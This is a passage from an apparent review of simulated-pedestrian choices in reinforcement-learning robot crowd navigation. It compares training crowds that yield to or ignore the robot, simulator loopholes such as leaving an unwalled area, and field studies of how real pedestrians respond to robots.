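The choice of training crowd made more than ten times as much difference as the method's two distinguishing features. The largest loss for any of the nine planners in any altered test crowd was 24 points, when the optimization-based planner faced hurrying people. In a smaller comparison with one training seed, tripling the permitted intrusion led to a loss of only 3.2 points.

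The intrusion limit was the part of the method most likely to keep the policies from depending on people to yield. As calculated earlier, a penalty for entering the places where people are about to be could make waiting worthwhile even if everyone yielded. Yao and colleagues' limit works in a similar way, yet the policies trained with it among yielding people still failed. This is probably partly because yielding people make the limit easy to meet. The algorithm measures intrusion at each step, after the person has begun to move aside, and the forecasts follow the person's movement. The limit also covers only the next two steps and allows a certain total intrusion per trip. Yao and colleagues didn't test these explanations, and a stricter limit might have worked better.

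As with CADRL, it is unclear whether the robot forced its way through or failed to recognize the danger. For the swapped crowds, Yao and colleagues report only success and collision rates, not travel times, distances to people or how far people moved aside. Either explanation would make the policy depend on people yielding. A penalty for displacing people addresses the first, while the second calls for training encounters that end in a collision unless the robot avoids it.

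### People looking at their phones

In *SoNIC*, Yao and colleagues conclude that training among people who ignore the robot is the more robust choice. They argue that some real pedestrians won't react because they are looking at their phones, and that a policy that assumes everyone will step aside has trouble when only some people do. Like Liu and colleagues, they also say that hiding the robot from simulated pedestrians keeps it from exploiting people's tendency to avoid it.

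The phone example supports the recommendation but doesn't quite match the simulation. The simulated people steer around one another, and none of them notice the robot. Someone absorbed in a phone may overlook other pedestrians too, and may look up at the last moment and jump aside. Phone users also walk among people who do notice the robot. The simulation is a harsher test than a street would be, so its 49.5% collision rate doesn't predict the rate on real pavements.

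Yao and colleagues were surprised that policies trained in a crowd that ignores the robot also did better among people who yield. They collided in 0.08% of those trips, compared with 0.93% for policies trained in the yielding crowd, or about 3 collisions against 35 in 3,750 trips. This advantage is uncertain because there were only three networks on each side, and the collision rates of those trained in the yielding crowd had a standard deviation of 0.76 percentage points. But there is reason to expect it. A robot that has learned to do all the avoiding gains extra clearance when the pedestrian does half of it, and the pedestrian can correct some of the robot's mistakes. Collision rates don't measure the side effects of this training, such as detours around people who would have made room.

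Training among pedestrians who ignore the robot and testing among pedestrians who yield gave the highest success rate of the four combinations, and some recent work tests only that one. *End-to-End Safe Social Navigation via Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Perception* (2026) hides the robot during training so that the policy takes full responsibility for avoiding people, then makes it visible in the tests for realism. *Learning Social Robot Navigation By Sensing Human Legs* (2026) does the same and calls the training condition "ghost mode". This training makes sense if the aim is a policy that doesn't rely on others. But a test among people who react can't confirm that it worked, because a policy that does rely on others also scores well.

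### Does the result hold for other methods?

Yao and colleagues swapped the crowds for only one method, in one simulator, with ORCA pedestrians. They trained the other learned planners in their comparison only among people who ignore the robot, so the paper doesn't show whether those planners would fail in the same way. They also drove a real robot through crowds on an outdoor terrace, but they describe individual encounters instead of giving collision rates, and they don't compare the two training crowds.

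*Learning Social Navigation from Internet Videos in the Policy State Space* makes a second comparison, using a different method and different pedestrians. Some policies trained among the recorded walkers described earlier, and others among the social force variant, which reacts to the robot. The rest trained among pedestrians controlled by Trajectron++, a network that predicts each person's next movement from the recent movements of the people and the robot. Each policy then faced all three crowds in the same 2,155 unseen scenes. The table gives success rates, with pedestrian collision rates in brackets.

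| Training crowd | Tested among recorded walkers | Tested among social force pedestrians | Tested among Trajectron++ pedestrians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded walkers | 91.4% (4.4%) | 93.4% (1.8%) | 91.9% (4.1%) |
| Social force pedestrians | 75.6% (21.1%) | 88.7% (7.6%) | 75.5% (21.8%) |
| Trajectron++ pedestrians | 90.0% (5.7%) | 93.3% (2.3%) | 91.3% (5.2%) |

The social force row shows the same pattern as the experiment by Yao and colleagues, but milder. The policy collided with pedestrians in 7.6% of trips among people who moved away from it and in 21.1% among people who didn't. In the recorded crowd, it also spent 0.44 seconds per trip within 1.2 metres of someone, compared with 0.19 seconds for the policy that had trained there. This is what one would expect of a policy trained among people who move away. The effect may be milder because the crowds were sparser, with an average of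 only 2.3 pedestrians at a time in the test videos.

Other results complicate this reading. The social force policy also did worse than the others among social force pedestrians, so training with these pedestrians seems to have produced a weaker policy in general. In Arena, a separate simulator, a version of the social force policy trained for longer hit a pedestrian in 39.4% of 160 scenarios, compared with 13.8% for the policy trained with the recorded crowd. Arena's social force pedestrians react to the robot, so people ignoring it can't be the cause there. The policy might depend on exactly how strongly pedestrians reacted in training, but the paper doesn't test this.

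The Trajectron++ policy lost almost no performance among recorded walkers. Its training pedestrians also responded to the robot's movements, so this kind of training doesn't always make a policy depend on people reacting. Pedestrians simulated by a network that imitates recorded people probably give way less reliably than those controlled by a formula that always pushes them away from the robot. If so, the harm comes from training among pedestrians who reliably yield, rather than from interaction itself. The paper doesn't report how often each kind of pedestrian made room, a measurement that would settle this.

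### Crowds in which only some people react

In the experiment by Yao and colleagues, either all 20 people avoid the robot or none do. The researchers mention mixed crowds as a problem but did not test them. Even in the test with hurrying people, nobody reacts to the robot.

In *Optimal-Horizon Social Robot Navigation in Heterogeneous Crowds*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested crowds of 20 pedestrians in which 0, 5 or 10 reacted to the robot and the rest ignored it. They used an extended version of CrowdNav in which the robot can see only 5 metres. The table gives collision rates over 250 trips for four of the planners. Liu and colleagues published the prediction-based policy in 2022. The last row is Shi and colleagues' own planner, which estimates from each person's movements whether that person is cooperating.

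| Planner | 0 of 20 react | 5 of 20 react | 10 of 20 react |
|---|---|---|---|
| ORCA | 24.4% | 15.2% | 7.2% |
| DS-RNN | 42.4% | 36.8% | 21.2% |
| Prediction-based policy | 10.0% | 7.2% | 5.6% |
| Shi and colleagues' planner | 11.6% | 7.2% | 2.8% |

Every planner collides less as more people react to the robot. ORCA's success rate rises from 66.4% to 84.8% and DS-RNN's from 51.2% to 70.0%. Because the planners didn't change between tests, their scores depend heavily on the share of cooperative people in the test. Shi and colleagues varied only the test crowd, so their results don't show what a policy trained in an always-yielding crowd would do in a mixed one.

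A simple estimate can fill part of the gap. Suppose each person adds to the risk of a collision independently of the others. Let a be the chance of a trip without a collision when everyone ignores the robot, b the same chance when everyone yields, and s the share of people who ignore it. Then

chance of a collision = 1 − a^s · b^(1−s)

We can check this formula against the mixed crowds. If we assume that DS-RNN would never collide when everyone yields, the formula predicts collision rates of 34% with 5 reacting people and 24% with 10, close to the measured 36.8% and 21.2%. For the prediction-based policy, it predicts 7.6% and 5.1%, and the measured rates were 7.2% and 5.6%. It is only a rough guide, because it overestimates ORCA's collision rates, predicting 19% and 13% when the measured rates were 15.2% and 7.2%.

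Applying it to the results from Yao and colleagues gives the following collision rates. The top and bottom rows are their measurements, and the three between are estimates.

| Share of people who ignore the robot | Policy trained among people who yield | Policy trained among people who ignore it |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.9% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 7% | 0.4% |
| 25% | 16% | 0.8% |
| 50% | 29% | 1.5% |
| 100% | 49.5% | 2.9% |

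If the estimate is about right, the policy trained in the yielding crowd would collide about eight times as often as it did in its training setting, even if only one person in ten ignored the robot. The estimate could be too low for dense crowds, where a person who wants to step aside may have no room because a neighbour walks straight on. It could also be too high, as it was for ORCA. Testing it would require putting a policy trained in an always-yielding crowd into a mixed one, which neither Yao and colleagues nor Shi and colleagues did.

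## Does making the simulated people ignore the robot solve the problem?

Developers rarely know what share of people will ignore their robot, so they usually train for the worst case by hiding the robot from every simulated pedestrian. A robot trained this way can't learn to count on people stepping aside, and it collides far less often when people don't react. But hiding the robot also changes which behaviors work in the simulation. Nobody makes room for the robot, people walk into it when it stands still, and it can get past the crowd by leaving the area where people walk.

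### How the setting spread

In 2020, Liu and colleagues made DS-RNN's robot invisible to the simulated people because they expected that a visible robot would learn to force everyone to yield. They report no test of this prediction. People ignore the robot in all six of their simulation experiments, which vary the robot's field of view (90, 180 or 360 degrees) and the number of people (10, 15 or 20), with 500 test trips per experiment.

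Later papers use the name CrowdNav++ for both the same group's 2022 prediction-based policy and its simulator. Liu and colleagues gave the same reason for hiding the robot, in the same words, and again didn't train a version among people who react. Other groups have since hidden the robot too. Martinez-Baselga, Riazuelo and Montano (2023), in *Improving robot navigation in crowded environments using intrinsic rewards*, hid it from ten ORCA pedestrians so that it had to do all the avoiding. Zhou and colleagues did so in 2025 to prevent overly aggressive behaviour, and Li and Garcke (2026), in *Diffusion Policies for Short-Horizon Planning in Robot Crowd Navigation*, argue that a robot can't exploit cooperation that people don't offer. *End-to-End Safe Social Navigation via Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Perception* also hides the robot, but uses an extended social force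 model that tracks which way each person is facing instead of ORCA.

Researchers had been making simulated people ignore the robot for years before there was direct evidence that policies come to depend on people who give way. Yao and colleagues provided that evidence by testing policies with a different kind of crowd from the one they were trained with.

Some researchers have other reasons for using people who don't react. *Learning Agile Navigation in Crowded Environments for Quadruped Robots* (2026) trains a four-legged robot among obstacles that move fast in straight lines. It argues that pedestrians who follow RVO, a forerunner of ORCA, slow down or freeze in a crowd, so the robot explores less, earns fewer rewards to learn from and has fewer fast encounters. The tests do use RVO pedestrians, of whom 20% take the robot into account in a simulated forest and 60% in a simulated public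 square.

*HiCrowd* (2026) tests planners in a crowd that replays recorded people and in one where ORCA pedestrians react to the robot. The recorded crowd tests whether a planner can reach its goal without making anyone change course. It also resembles people overlooking a small robot.

Chen and colleagues considered the visible setting closer to reality because the robot and people affect each other there. But its pedestrians always yield, unlike real ones. The invisible setting omits the robot's influence on people but errs on the side of safety, at least for collisions.

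### Does it stop the robot from being rude?

Making the simulated people ignore the robot removes the incentive to rely on them yielding. In the earlier example, pushing through was worthwhile under DS-RNN's reward if the person stepped aside more than about 97% of the time. People who ignore the robot almost never step aside, except by chance, for instance to avoid someone else, so staying on a collision course earns about −20 points.

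This setup doesn't discourage the robot from cutting in front of people, as long as it doesn't touch them. If a robot crosses 30 centimetres in front of a walking person, a real person would probably brake or swerve. A simulated person who can't see the robot keeps walking, and DS-RNN's closeness penalty ends at 25 centimetres, so the robot isn't penalised.

The 2022 tests by Liu and colleagues show that this happens. They measured the share of time steps in which the robot was in a place that someone would occupy within the next five steps. All the simulated people ignored the robot, both in these tests and during the learned policies' training.

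| Planner | Success | Time spent in someone's upcoming path |
|---|---|---|
| ORCA | 69.0% | 19.6% |
| DS-RNN | 64.0% | 23.9% |
| CrowdNav++, straight-line forecasts | 87.0% | 7.0% |
| CrowdNav++, neural-network forecasts | 89.0% | 4.2% |

DS-RNN spent almost a quarter of its time in someone's way, even though its designers had made the simulated people ignore the robot to prevent aggression. Liu and colleagues themselves describe its behaviour and ORCA's in one example as "notably more aggressive and impolite" than that of their new policy, CrowdNav++. The improvement in CrowdNav++ comes largely from a penalty for entering places where people are about to be, and both versions of the policy were trained with people who ignored the robot.

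This measure works well because people ignore the robot, so their later positions show where they wanted to go. When people can see the robot, someone who jumps aside ends up somewhere else, so a robot that forced the jump would appear to have kept clear. The invisible setting shows whose path the robot crosses, but not how crossing it affects that person.

### Driving around the crowd

People in the CrowdNav++ simulator start and finish inside a 12-by-12-metre square, so few of them walk outside it. The original version has no walls, so a robot can leave the square, go around the crowd and come back in near its goal. The simulator counts this trip as a success.

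Li and Garcke found that the robot went out of bounds in 16.1% of CrowdNav++'s successful trips, 31.8% of ORCA's and 19.8% of their own planner's. ORCA had the highest rate although it does not learn, so going out of bounds need not be something a policy learns in training. A planner that keeps turning away from people can drift out of the square if nothing stops it.

Training can reinforce a learned policy's habit of going around crowds. A rough calculation can combine CrowdNav++'s rewards of 10 for reaching the goal and −20 for a collision with Li and Garcke's discount of 0.99 per quarter-second step. A 3-metre detour at 1 metre per second adds twelve steps, which lowers the value of the goal reward from 10 to about 8.9. The reward for progress adds up to the same total on any route, apart from discounting. The robot would therefore get more reward on average by going around whenever the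 route through the crowd carried a collision risk above about 4%.

The path lengths in the 2022 results are consistent with long detours. CrowdNav++'s successful trips, using straight-line forecasts, averaged 20.14 metres, while the longest straight line within the square, its diagonal, is 17 metres. Some of the extra distance comes from dodging people inside the square, and the average doesn't separate that from the detours.

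#### Adding walls

Li and Garcke then put walls around the square and counted crossing them as a collision. They kept the rest of the simulator and retrained the learned planners from scratch. Their own planner uses a diffusion policy, which refines random numbers over several steps into a plan of five velocity commands covering 1.25 seconds. The robot carries out the first command and then makes a new plan. For comparison, they also trained a version that generates only one command at a time.

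The table shows success rates with and without walls. The fourth column is a calculation of what the success rate would be if every successful trip that left the square had failed and nothing else had changed.

| Planner | Success without walls | Successful trips that left the square | Expected success if those trips failed | Measured success with walls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORCA | 69.0% | 31.8% | 47.1% | 47.0% |
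| CrowdNav++ | 87.0% | 16.1% | 73.0% | 74.5% |
| Li and Garcke, one command | 86.2% | 18.7% | 70.1% | 73.7% |
| Li and Garcke, five commands | 90.6% | 19.8% | 72.7% | 84.7% |

CrowdNav++ did only 1.5 points better than the calculation predicts, which is within the variation between its three training runs (a standard deviation of 2.1 points). Training inside the walls apparently did little to teach it another way through. The planner that generates five commands at a time did 12 points better than predicted, so a policy can learn to cross this crowd without leaving the square. Most of that gain seems to come from planning several steps ahead, since the one-command version gained only 3.6 points.

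The comparison is less exact than the table suggests because Li and Garcke took the 87.0% and 69.0% from the 2022 paper instead of rerunning those planners. The drops for CrowdNav++ and ORCA therefore also include any differences between the two groups' setups. The setups do seem to differ for ORCA, whose successful trips averaged 14.77 seconds in 2022 and 21.26 seconds with walls. Removing the trips that went out of bounds can't explain that increase, so ORCA's near-perfect match with the calculation may be partly luck.

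Li and Garcke also misstate their planner's lead over the retrained CrowdNav++. They report 11.7 percentage points, but their table gives success rates of 84.7% and 74.5%, a lead of 10.2 points, and their text repeats the 74.5% elsewhere. Their planner is still clearly ahead.

#### Walls in the real world

The missing walls also matter outside the simulator. Liu and colleagues tested CrowdNav++ on a small wheeled robot in a 5-by-5-metre indoor space with one to four people, who walked slowly because the robot's top speed was 0.5 metres per second. The robot succeeded in 15 of 18 trials. In the other three, it turned too widely and hit a wall, and Liu and colleagues concluded that future work has to take such constraints into account. Eighteen trials are too few for a reliable failure rate, but one would expect a policy trained without walls to hit them.

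Li and Garcke blame the absence of walls, not the invisible setting, but they didn't test a crowd that reacts. The invisible setting probably contributes, because a robot has less reason to go around people who step aside. Adding walls solves this part of the problem even if the simulated people still ignore the robot.

A robot can still keep away from people inside a walled square. Martinez-Baselga and colleagues found that adding randomness to a policy through noise in its network's weights led it to favour safe places far from people. It took 13.97 seconds on average to reach its goal, compared with 11.32 for the original method, and succeeded slightly less often (93.7% against 94.0%). They had better results with a bonus for visiting unfamiliar situations, including those close to people. The best version in that test succeeded in 97.1% of trips and took 11.01 seconds on average. Some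 of the excessive caution of policies trained this way may therefore come from too little exploration, which is easier to fix than the pedestrians' behaviour.

### Being hit while standing still

Stopping is often sensible when a robot can't tell which way someone will turn, but it offers little protection in the invisible setting. A person's ORCA rule has no half-plane for the robot, so someone whose route leads through the robot's position walks into it. The simulator then ends the trip and deducts the full collision penalty, even if the robot was standing still.

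The danger depends on the crowd. The CrowdNav++ simulator puts 20 people in 144 square metres and, as in the earlier estimate, the robot touches anyone whose centre passes within 0.6 metres of its own. A person walking at 1 metre per second sweeps a strip of 1.2 square metres every second, so 20 people sweep 24 square metres, a sixth of the floor. People would therefore bump into a robot standing at a random spot about once every six seconds, and the chance of a hit during a 2.5-second wait is about 34%.

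In the earlier comparison between pushing and waiting, a 2.5-second wait always worked and was worth 9.04 points under DS-RNN's reward. A 34% collision risk lowers that to about −0.9. Even driving blindly at full speed would raise the collision rate by only about 30%. A trained robot can do much better than these figures suggest, because it can choose where to stop and step aside when someone approaches. But it has to learn to keep dodging, and it isn't rewarded for standing still and letting people walk around it.

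Some of these collisions may be impossible to avoid. People's top speeds in this simulator range from 0.5 to 1.5 metres per second, so about half of them can walk faster than the robot can drive. Liu and colleagues tested a version of CrowdNav++ that received everyone's true positions for the next five steps. It still failed in 10% of trips, and the version with straight-line forecasts failed in 13%. In an easier crowd, where everyone had the same top speed and nobody changed goals at random, both versions failed in 6%. Better forecasts can't remove the remaining failures, but the paper doesn't show how many were timeouts or how many happened because someone walked into the robot.

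#### Whose fault was it?

Gaydashenko, Kudenko and Shpilman (2020), in *A comparative evaluation of machine learning methods for robot navigation*, did separate collisions by who was moving. They sent a virtual robot through recorded crowds at Grand Central Station in New York. The pedestrians couldn't react to it because no robot had been present during the recording. Two of their planners avoided people's predicted positions using D* Lite, an algorithm that keeps updating a route. The other two were SA-CADRL, a learned policy from 2017, and a version of it that they modified to move on a grid and trained further among the recorded people. The table gives the collisions in 1,000 trips.

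| Planner | Person reached a stationary robot | Both were moving | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| D* Lite, random forest forecasts | 0 | 67 | 67 |
| D* Lite, neural-network forecasts | 0 | 25 | 25 |
| SA-CADRL | 183 | 8 | 191 |
| SA-CADRL, grid version | 51 | 3 | 54 |

The ranking depends on which collisions count. D* Lite with neural-network forecasts has the fewest total collisions and SA-CADRL the most. But both learned policies have fewer collisions than D* Lite when only those between a moving robot and a moving person count. Gaydashenko and colleagues prefer the second count. They argue that real people are unlikely to walk into a stationary robot, and that the robot wouldn't be to blame if they did.

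Collisions with a stationary robot fell from 183 to 51 with training among the recorded people. This is consistent with the idea that a robot trained in a crowd that ignores it learns to get out of the way instead of waiting. But the modified version could also move backwards, which SA-CADRL could not, so the training may not explain the whole reduction.

The categories are coarse because the simulation divides the station into cells about as wide as the distance a person walks in two thirds of a second. Sharing a cell counts as a collision even without contact, and a robot that moves slowly within one cell counts as stationary. A more basic problem is that a robot that darts in front of someone and then stops would also be classed as stationary, so it would not be blamed for the collision.

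*Responsibility and Engagement* (2025) proposes finer measures based on how both parties move. Responsibility estimates how much each party did to defuse a conflict, and Engagement estimates how much each did to make it worse. A robot that cut in and stopped would score badly on Engagement. When the simulated people ignore the robot, though, it gets nearly all the responsibility because they never try to avoid it.

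*Following the Human Thread in Social Navigation* (2024) gives some idea of how often collisions happen because the robot drives into people, though in a different task, where the robot has to find a simulated person without colliding with them. In 100 failed episodes that the researchers reviewed, the robot walked straight into the person in only 3. In 22, it collided while backing away to make room, and in 28 its surroundings left it no way out. When the simulated people used ORCA, and so could slow down or turn slightly, the collision rate fell by 20 percentage points. Much of the original collision rate was therefore due to how the people moved, but the lower rate doesn't show that the robot had become better at avoiding them.

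#### When waiting is penalised twice

A reward function can make waiting even less attractive. Malmir, Rahmati and colleagues (2026), in *TASC*, trained a service robot among social force pedestrians with a penalty of 50 for a collision and the same penalty for running out of time. A robot that expects to run out of time then has little reason not to risk a collision by trying to squeeze through. The two outcomes aren't quite equivalent, though, because the learning algorithm adds an estimate of future reward when time runs out.

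The resulting policy ran out of time in fewer than 0.5% of trips at every crowd size, but its rate of collisions with pedestrians rose from 4.5% with five people to 17.4% with ten. Malmir and colleagues present this as a trade-off between making progress and staying safe. They didn't vary the timeout penalty in this experiment, so it doesn't show how much the penalty contributed to the collisions. In a crowd that ignores the robot, such a penalty would further discourage waiting, because people already walk into the robot when it waits.

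### Never being given room

A robot trained among simulated people who ignore it can learn to predict their movements and move through existing gaps, but it can't learn that edging forward sometimes opens a new one.

Suppose two people, each with a radius of 0.3 metres, stand with their centres 1.1 metres apart, leaving a gap of 0.5 metres. A robot with the same radius needs 0.6 metres, so it would fit if each person moved aside by 5 centimetres. Real people often make such small adjustments for one another. ORCA pedestrians who could see the robot would make them too, but in the invisible setting the gap stays at 0.5 metres however slowly and politely the robot approaches. The robot collides whenever it tries to pass, and after enough attempts it learns to treat slightly narrow gaps as impassable.

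Hiding the robot from the simulated people therefore brings back the assumption behind the museum robots of the 1990s, and that assumption is one cause of the freezing robot problem.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge the mismatch in the conclusion of the CrowdNav++ paper, where they list two limitations. The first is that their simulated people are "far from realistic", which they propose to address with a better pedestrian model or recordings of real people. The second is that their assumption that people never react to the robot "does not hold", so future work has to include mutual influence. In context, the second limitation is about real people, who do react. Liu and colleagues don't say that the assumption caused any of their failures, and they don't withdraw their reason for hiding the robot in training.

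In their 2020 paper, Liu and colleagues found it difficult to measure the robot's social awareness or build it into the design, because the robot doesn't affect the simulated people. A reward can't penalise the robot for making people stop if they never stop for it.

Nobody has yet shown how much this lack of practice matters. Learned policies don't necessarily freeze in the invisible setting. In tests with 10 to 20 people, many of them standing in groups, DS-RNN ran out of time less often than ORCA and the social force planner. But 20 people in a 12-by-12-metre square is only about 0.14 people per square metre, below the range of 0.2 to 0.55 in which the experiment mentioned earlier found a threefold drop in performance. At this density, a robot can usually wait for an opening or go around, so it rarely needs anyone to make room.

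Yao and colleagues measured a near-zero collision rate when such policies met people who react, but their crowd was just as sparse, so this result doesn't settle the question either. The drawback would be longer travel times and paths in a denser crowd that reacts.

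## How do people respond to a real robot?

In experiments and street recordings, most people who notice a robot make way for it, sometimes more readily than they would for another person. A robot that never learns to ask for room therefore misses out on space that people would often have given it. Other people notice the robot late or not at all, and none of the studies described below measured how many. Simulated pedestrians who react to the robot and those who ignore it therefore both resemble some real people.

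### A robot that holds its course

In *How do walkers avoid a mobile robot crossing their way?* (2016), Vassallo, Olivier and colleagues tested how people respond to a robot that does not avoid them. The wheeled robot, 1.42 metres tall and weighing 25 kilograms, crossed a gymnasium in a straight line at a constant 1.4 metres per second, about walking speed. Seven volunteers came through a gap in a high wall and found the robot crossing at right angles to their path. The researchers timed it to reach the crossing point up to 0.6 seconds before or after the walker, and analysed 243 trials.

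To see who gave way, the researchers calculated at each moment how close the walker and the robot would pass if neither changed speed or direction. They made this distance positive if the walker was going to pass first and negative if the robot was, so a change of sign means that the expected passing order has switched.

The walkers avoided the robot every time and let it pass first in 58% of trials. The walker was initially on course to pass first in 174 trials, but gave up the lead in 70 of them (40%). No walker who was initially on course to pass second ended up passing first.

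Walkers who gave up a lead and let the robot go first changed the predicted passing distance by a median of 0.90 metres, compared with 0.46 metres for those who were behind from the start. A simulated pedestrian who follows ORCA would rarely give up a lead, because ORCA picks the smallest change that avoids contact, and for someone slightly ahead that usually means getting further ahead. The volunteers were therefore more willing to yield, in this respect, than simulated pedestrians who are meant to always give way.

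They also left more room. At their closest point, walker and robot were on average 0.83 metres apart, measured between their centres, which is about the distance two pedestrians keep in similar conditions (0.81 metres). In the earlier head-on example, two agents following ORCA pass 0.60 metres apart.

In the earlier example, a robot trained with these seven people to maximise DS-RNN's reward would learn to push through. In about 180 of the trials, the robot and the walker were heading for a close pass, and the walker always prevented a collision. If the trials were independent, we could be 95% confident that these walkers fail to avoid the robot less than 1.7% of the time. That is below the collision risk of up to 3.2% that the robot would accept to save 2.5 seconds.

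But seven people are a small sample. If a third of all people refused to make way, there would still be about a 6% chance that none of the seven volunteers would refuse. The researchers had also told the volunteers that a moving obstacle might interfere with them, so they were unlikely to overlook it.

### A robot that does its share

Vassallo and colleagues offered three explanations for the walkers' caution. The walkers didn't know how the robot was controlled or where it was going, they had no experience with such machines, and a collision with a heavy metal object could hurt their legs. A follow-up experiment used the same model of robot but changed how it moved.

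In *How do walkers behave when crossing the way of a mobile robot* (Vassallo, Olivier and colleagues, 2018), ten volunteers crossed paths with a robot that imitated the way people avoid one another. When two people cross paths, both adjust, and the one who passes second adjusts more. According to *Collision avoidance between two walkers*, both change direction, but only the second person also changes speed. The robot changed course two metres before the crossing point, either to pass behind a walker who was ahead or to pass further in front of one who was behind.

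| | Robot held its course | Robot did its share |
|---|---|---|
| Trials analysed | 243 | 279 |
| Walker ahead throughout | 104 | 144 |
| Walker behind throughout | 69 | 110 |
| Walker ahead at first, then gave way | 70 | 22 |
| Walker behind at first, then passed first | 0 | 3 |
| Share of initial leads given up | 40% | 13% |

Walkers who were set to pass ahead of the robot gave way about a third as often when it reacted to them as when it held its course. With the robot that held its course, they tended to give way if they would pass less than about 0.8 metres ahead of it. With the robot that reacted, the threshold fell to about 0.4 metres. The robot had the same weight and appearance in both experiments, so fear of its weight or appearance alone can't explain the difference.

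The robot's movement may not be the whole explanation either. The researchers told the second group that the robot could adapt its path to theirs, but told the first group only about an obstacle. A walker who expects the robot to cooperate has less reason to give up a lead, even before the robot moves. Separating the two effects would require giving both groups the same instructions.

Both experiments covered only paths that cross at right angles, so they do not directly test the head-on encounter worked through earlier. *Waist rotation angle as indicator of probable human collision-avoidance direction* notes that it remains unclear how people behave when they meet a robot head-on.

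### Robots on the street

Unlike volunteers in a gymnasium, people at a market don't expect to meet a robot, and they have other things to look at. For *Pedestrian-Robot Interactions on Autonomous Crowd Navigation* (2022), Paez-Granados, He and colleagues drove a robot called Qolo through crowds in Lausanne, Switzerland. They recorded 95 trials at a junction of six streets during a farmers' market and 15 at a Christmas market, where the density reached almost one person per square metre. Qolo is a powered wheelchair that carries its user standing up, and it had a rider on board.

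Its controllers were reactive, meaning they calculated each movement from the current positions of people and obstacles. They were not trained on simulated crowds, so the trials are evidence about pedestrians but not about learned policies. One controller steered around people and another mostly slowed down. In a third mode, called shared control, the rider chose the direction and the slowing controller helped avoid people.

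The robot touched a pedestrian or their belongings seven times, always with its front bumper. That is 6% of the 110 trials. The contacts appear in a comparison of 52 trials with similar crowds:

| Mode | Trials | Contacts |
|---|---|---|
| Steering around people | 16 | 2 |
| Slowing down | 20 | 2 |
| Shared control | 16 | 3 |

Paez-Granados and colleagues acknowledge that these numbers are too small to rank the modes. In five of the contacts, the rider or a supervisor pressed the emergency stop. The other two were light knocks against a pedestrian's shopping trolley, which the pedestrian didn't notice.

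The researchers suggest causes for five contacts, all of them limitations of the robot. In two, the robot couldn't accelerate as quickly as the pedestrian. In one, it couldn't move sideways, and in two its sensors missed people who were close to an obstacle. None of the suggested causes involves someone walking into the robot while it stood still, which fits the argument by Gaydashenko and colleagues that real people are unlikely to do so. The evidence is weaker for the robot's sides and back, because only the front bumper had a contact sensor. Elsewhere, the researchers relied on what they saw and on the recordings.

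A rough calculation suggests that most of these pedestrians did not ignore the robot. Their average density was about 0.12 people per square metre, close to the 0.14 in the CrowdNav++ simulator. With the simulator's body sizes and a walking speed of 1 metre per second, people who ignored a robot would walk into it about once every seven seconds unless it got out of their way. The robot covered about 5 kilometres at the farmers' market and never drove faster than about 1.3 metres per second, so it was moving for at least an hour, long enough for more than 500 collisions. The robot's own avoidance prevented some of these, and some people at a market stand still, so the gap between 500 and the actual seven does not measure how much people gave way. But the gap would be hard to explain if most of them had ignored the robot.

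People made enough room for the robot to get through, but not enough for it to keep its speed. Its shared-control trips took about three times as long in the least dense crowds as on an empty street, and about five times as long in the densest. There were three contacts in the 20 trips at medium density and none in the 13 trips through the densest crowds. Paez-Granados and colleagues suggest that the robot can respond more easily to people moving together in a stream than to people walking in all directions.

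#### Keeping a distance

*Assessing pedestrian responses to autonomous and personal mobility robots* (Wojcikiewicz, Billard and Paez-Granados, 2026) compares how people move near a robot and near another person. It uses four sets of recordings from Europe, North America and Asia, including the Lausanne recordings. The researchers counted an encounter when a pedestrian was roughly facing the robot or person and would come within 0.8 metres of them in the next three seconds.

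People turned and changed speed near robots almost exactly as they did near other people. In Lausanne, the average difference in turning rate was less than 2 degrees per second. Sudden swerves and stops were also similar. The visible setting likewise assumes that people respond to a robot as they do to each other.

People left more space around moving robots than around one another. The table gives the extra clearance at close range, in metres. Peak densities were typically about 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 people per square metre.

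| Recordings | Robot speed | Low density | Medium density | High density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Texas campus (SCAND) | mostly about 1.5 m/s | 0.23 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| Lausanne (CrowdBot) | up to 1.3 m/s | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.08 |

The differences were small and inconsistent around a robot at Stanford that mostly stood still. The fourth set, from Seoul, contained too few encounters to support a conclusion.

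Wojcikiewicz and colleagues think people resolve conflicts early through small adjustments that add up to a wider gap without any abrupt movement. In Texas, people had less freedom to do this in a crowd, and the extra clearance fell from 23 to 5 centimetres. A programmer could reproduce some of this clearance in an ORCA pedestrian by adding a few centimetres to the robot's radius, but that fixed margin wouldn't shrink as the crowd got denser.

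Averages like these can hide a minority who don't react. The researchers used walking direction to infer whether somebody could see the robot, so a person looking at a phone can count as having seen it. They also excluded pairs who kept moving together, to stop friends walking side by side from distorting the distances. The results therefore don't show whether groups make way less readily than individuals.

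### Counting on cooperation in a crowded cafeteria

*Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds* (Trautman, Ma and colleagues, 2013) tested whether a robot can rely on people to make room in a dense crowd. For three months, the researchers drove a robot through the lunchtime crowd in a university cafeteria, on a 6-metre route between the buffet, the pizza counter and the soda fountain. They completed 488 runs out of about 800 attempts, with five to thirty customers present.

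Their planner predicts the robot's path and everyone else's together. It generates many possible futures, each containing one path for the robot and one for every person it is tracking. It then weights each future according to how well everyone keeps apart. For every pair at every moment, it multiplies the weight by

1 − α · exp(−d / 2h²)

where d is the distance between the two, h sets the safety margin and α, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly closeness counts. The robot takes the first step of its own path in the most likely future and then recalculates. Since people's paths vary along with the robot's, the most likely future can be one in which somebody moves aside. The planner has two versions. The simpler one assumes a single known destination for each person, and the other allows for several, such as the different food counters.

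A planner that left out cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often as a cooperative planner with several destinations, and more than twice as often as a simpler cooperative planner. At densities near one person per square metre, the cooperative planner with several destinations did about as well as a human driving the robot by remote control. A conventional reactive planner failed above 0.55 people per square metre.

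The robot became safer when its planner expected customers to make room, which suggests that they did. If they had ignored the robot, that expectation should have made it less safe. The evidence is indirect because the results measure how well the robot did, not how far people moved. The planner also models how people avoid one another, which could have improved its predictions even if nobody reacted to the robot. And a member of the team had to stay within a few metres of the robot on every run, which Trautman and colleagues say probably influenced the crowd.

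People in dense crowds also cooperate in ways that none of these models include. Mavrogiannis and colleagues note that a pedestrian may gesture for someone to pass, which is rare where there is plenty of space.

### People who don't notice the robot

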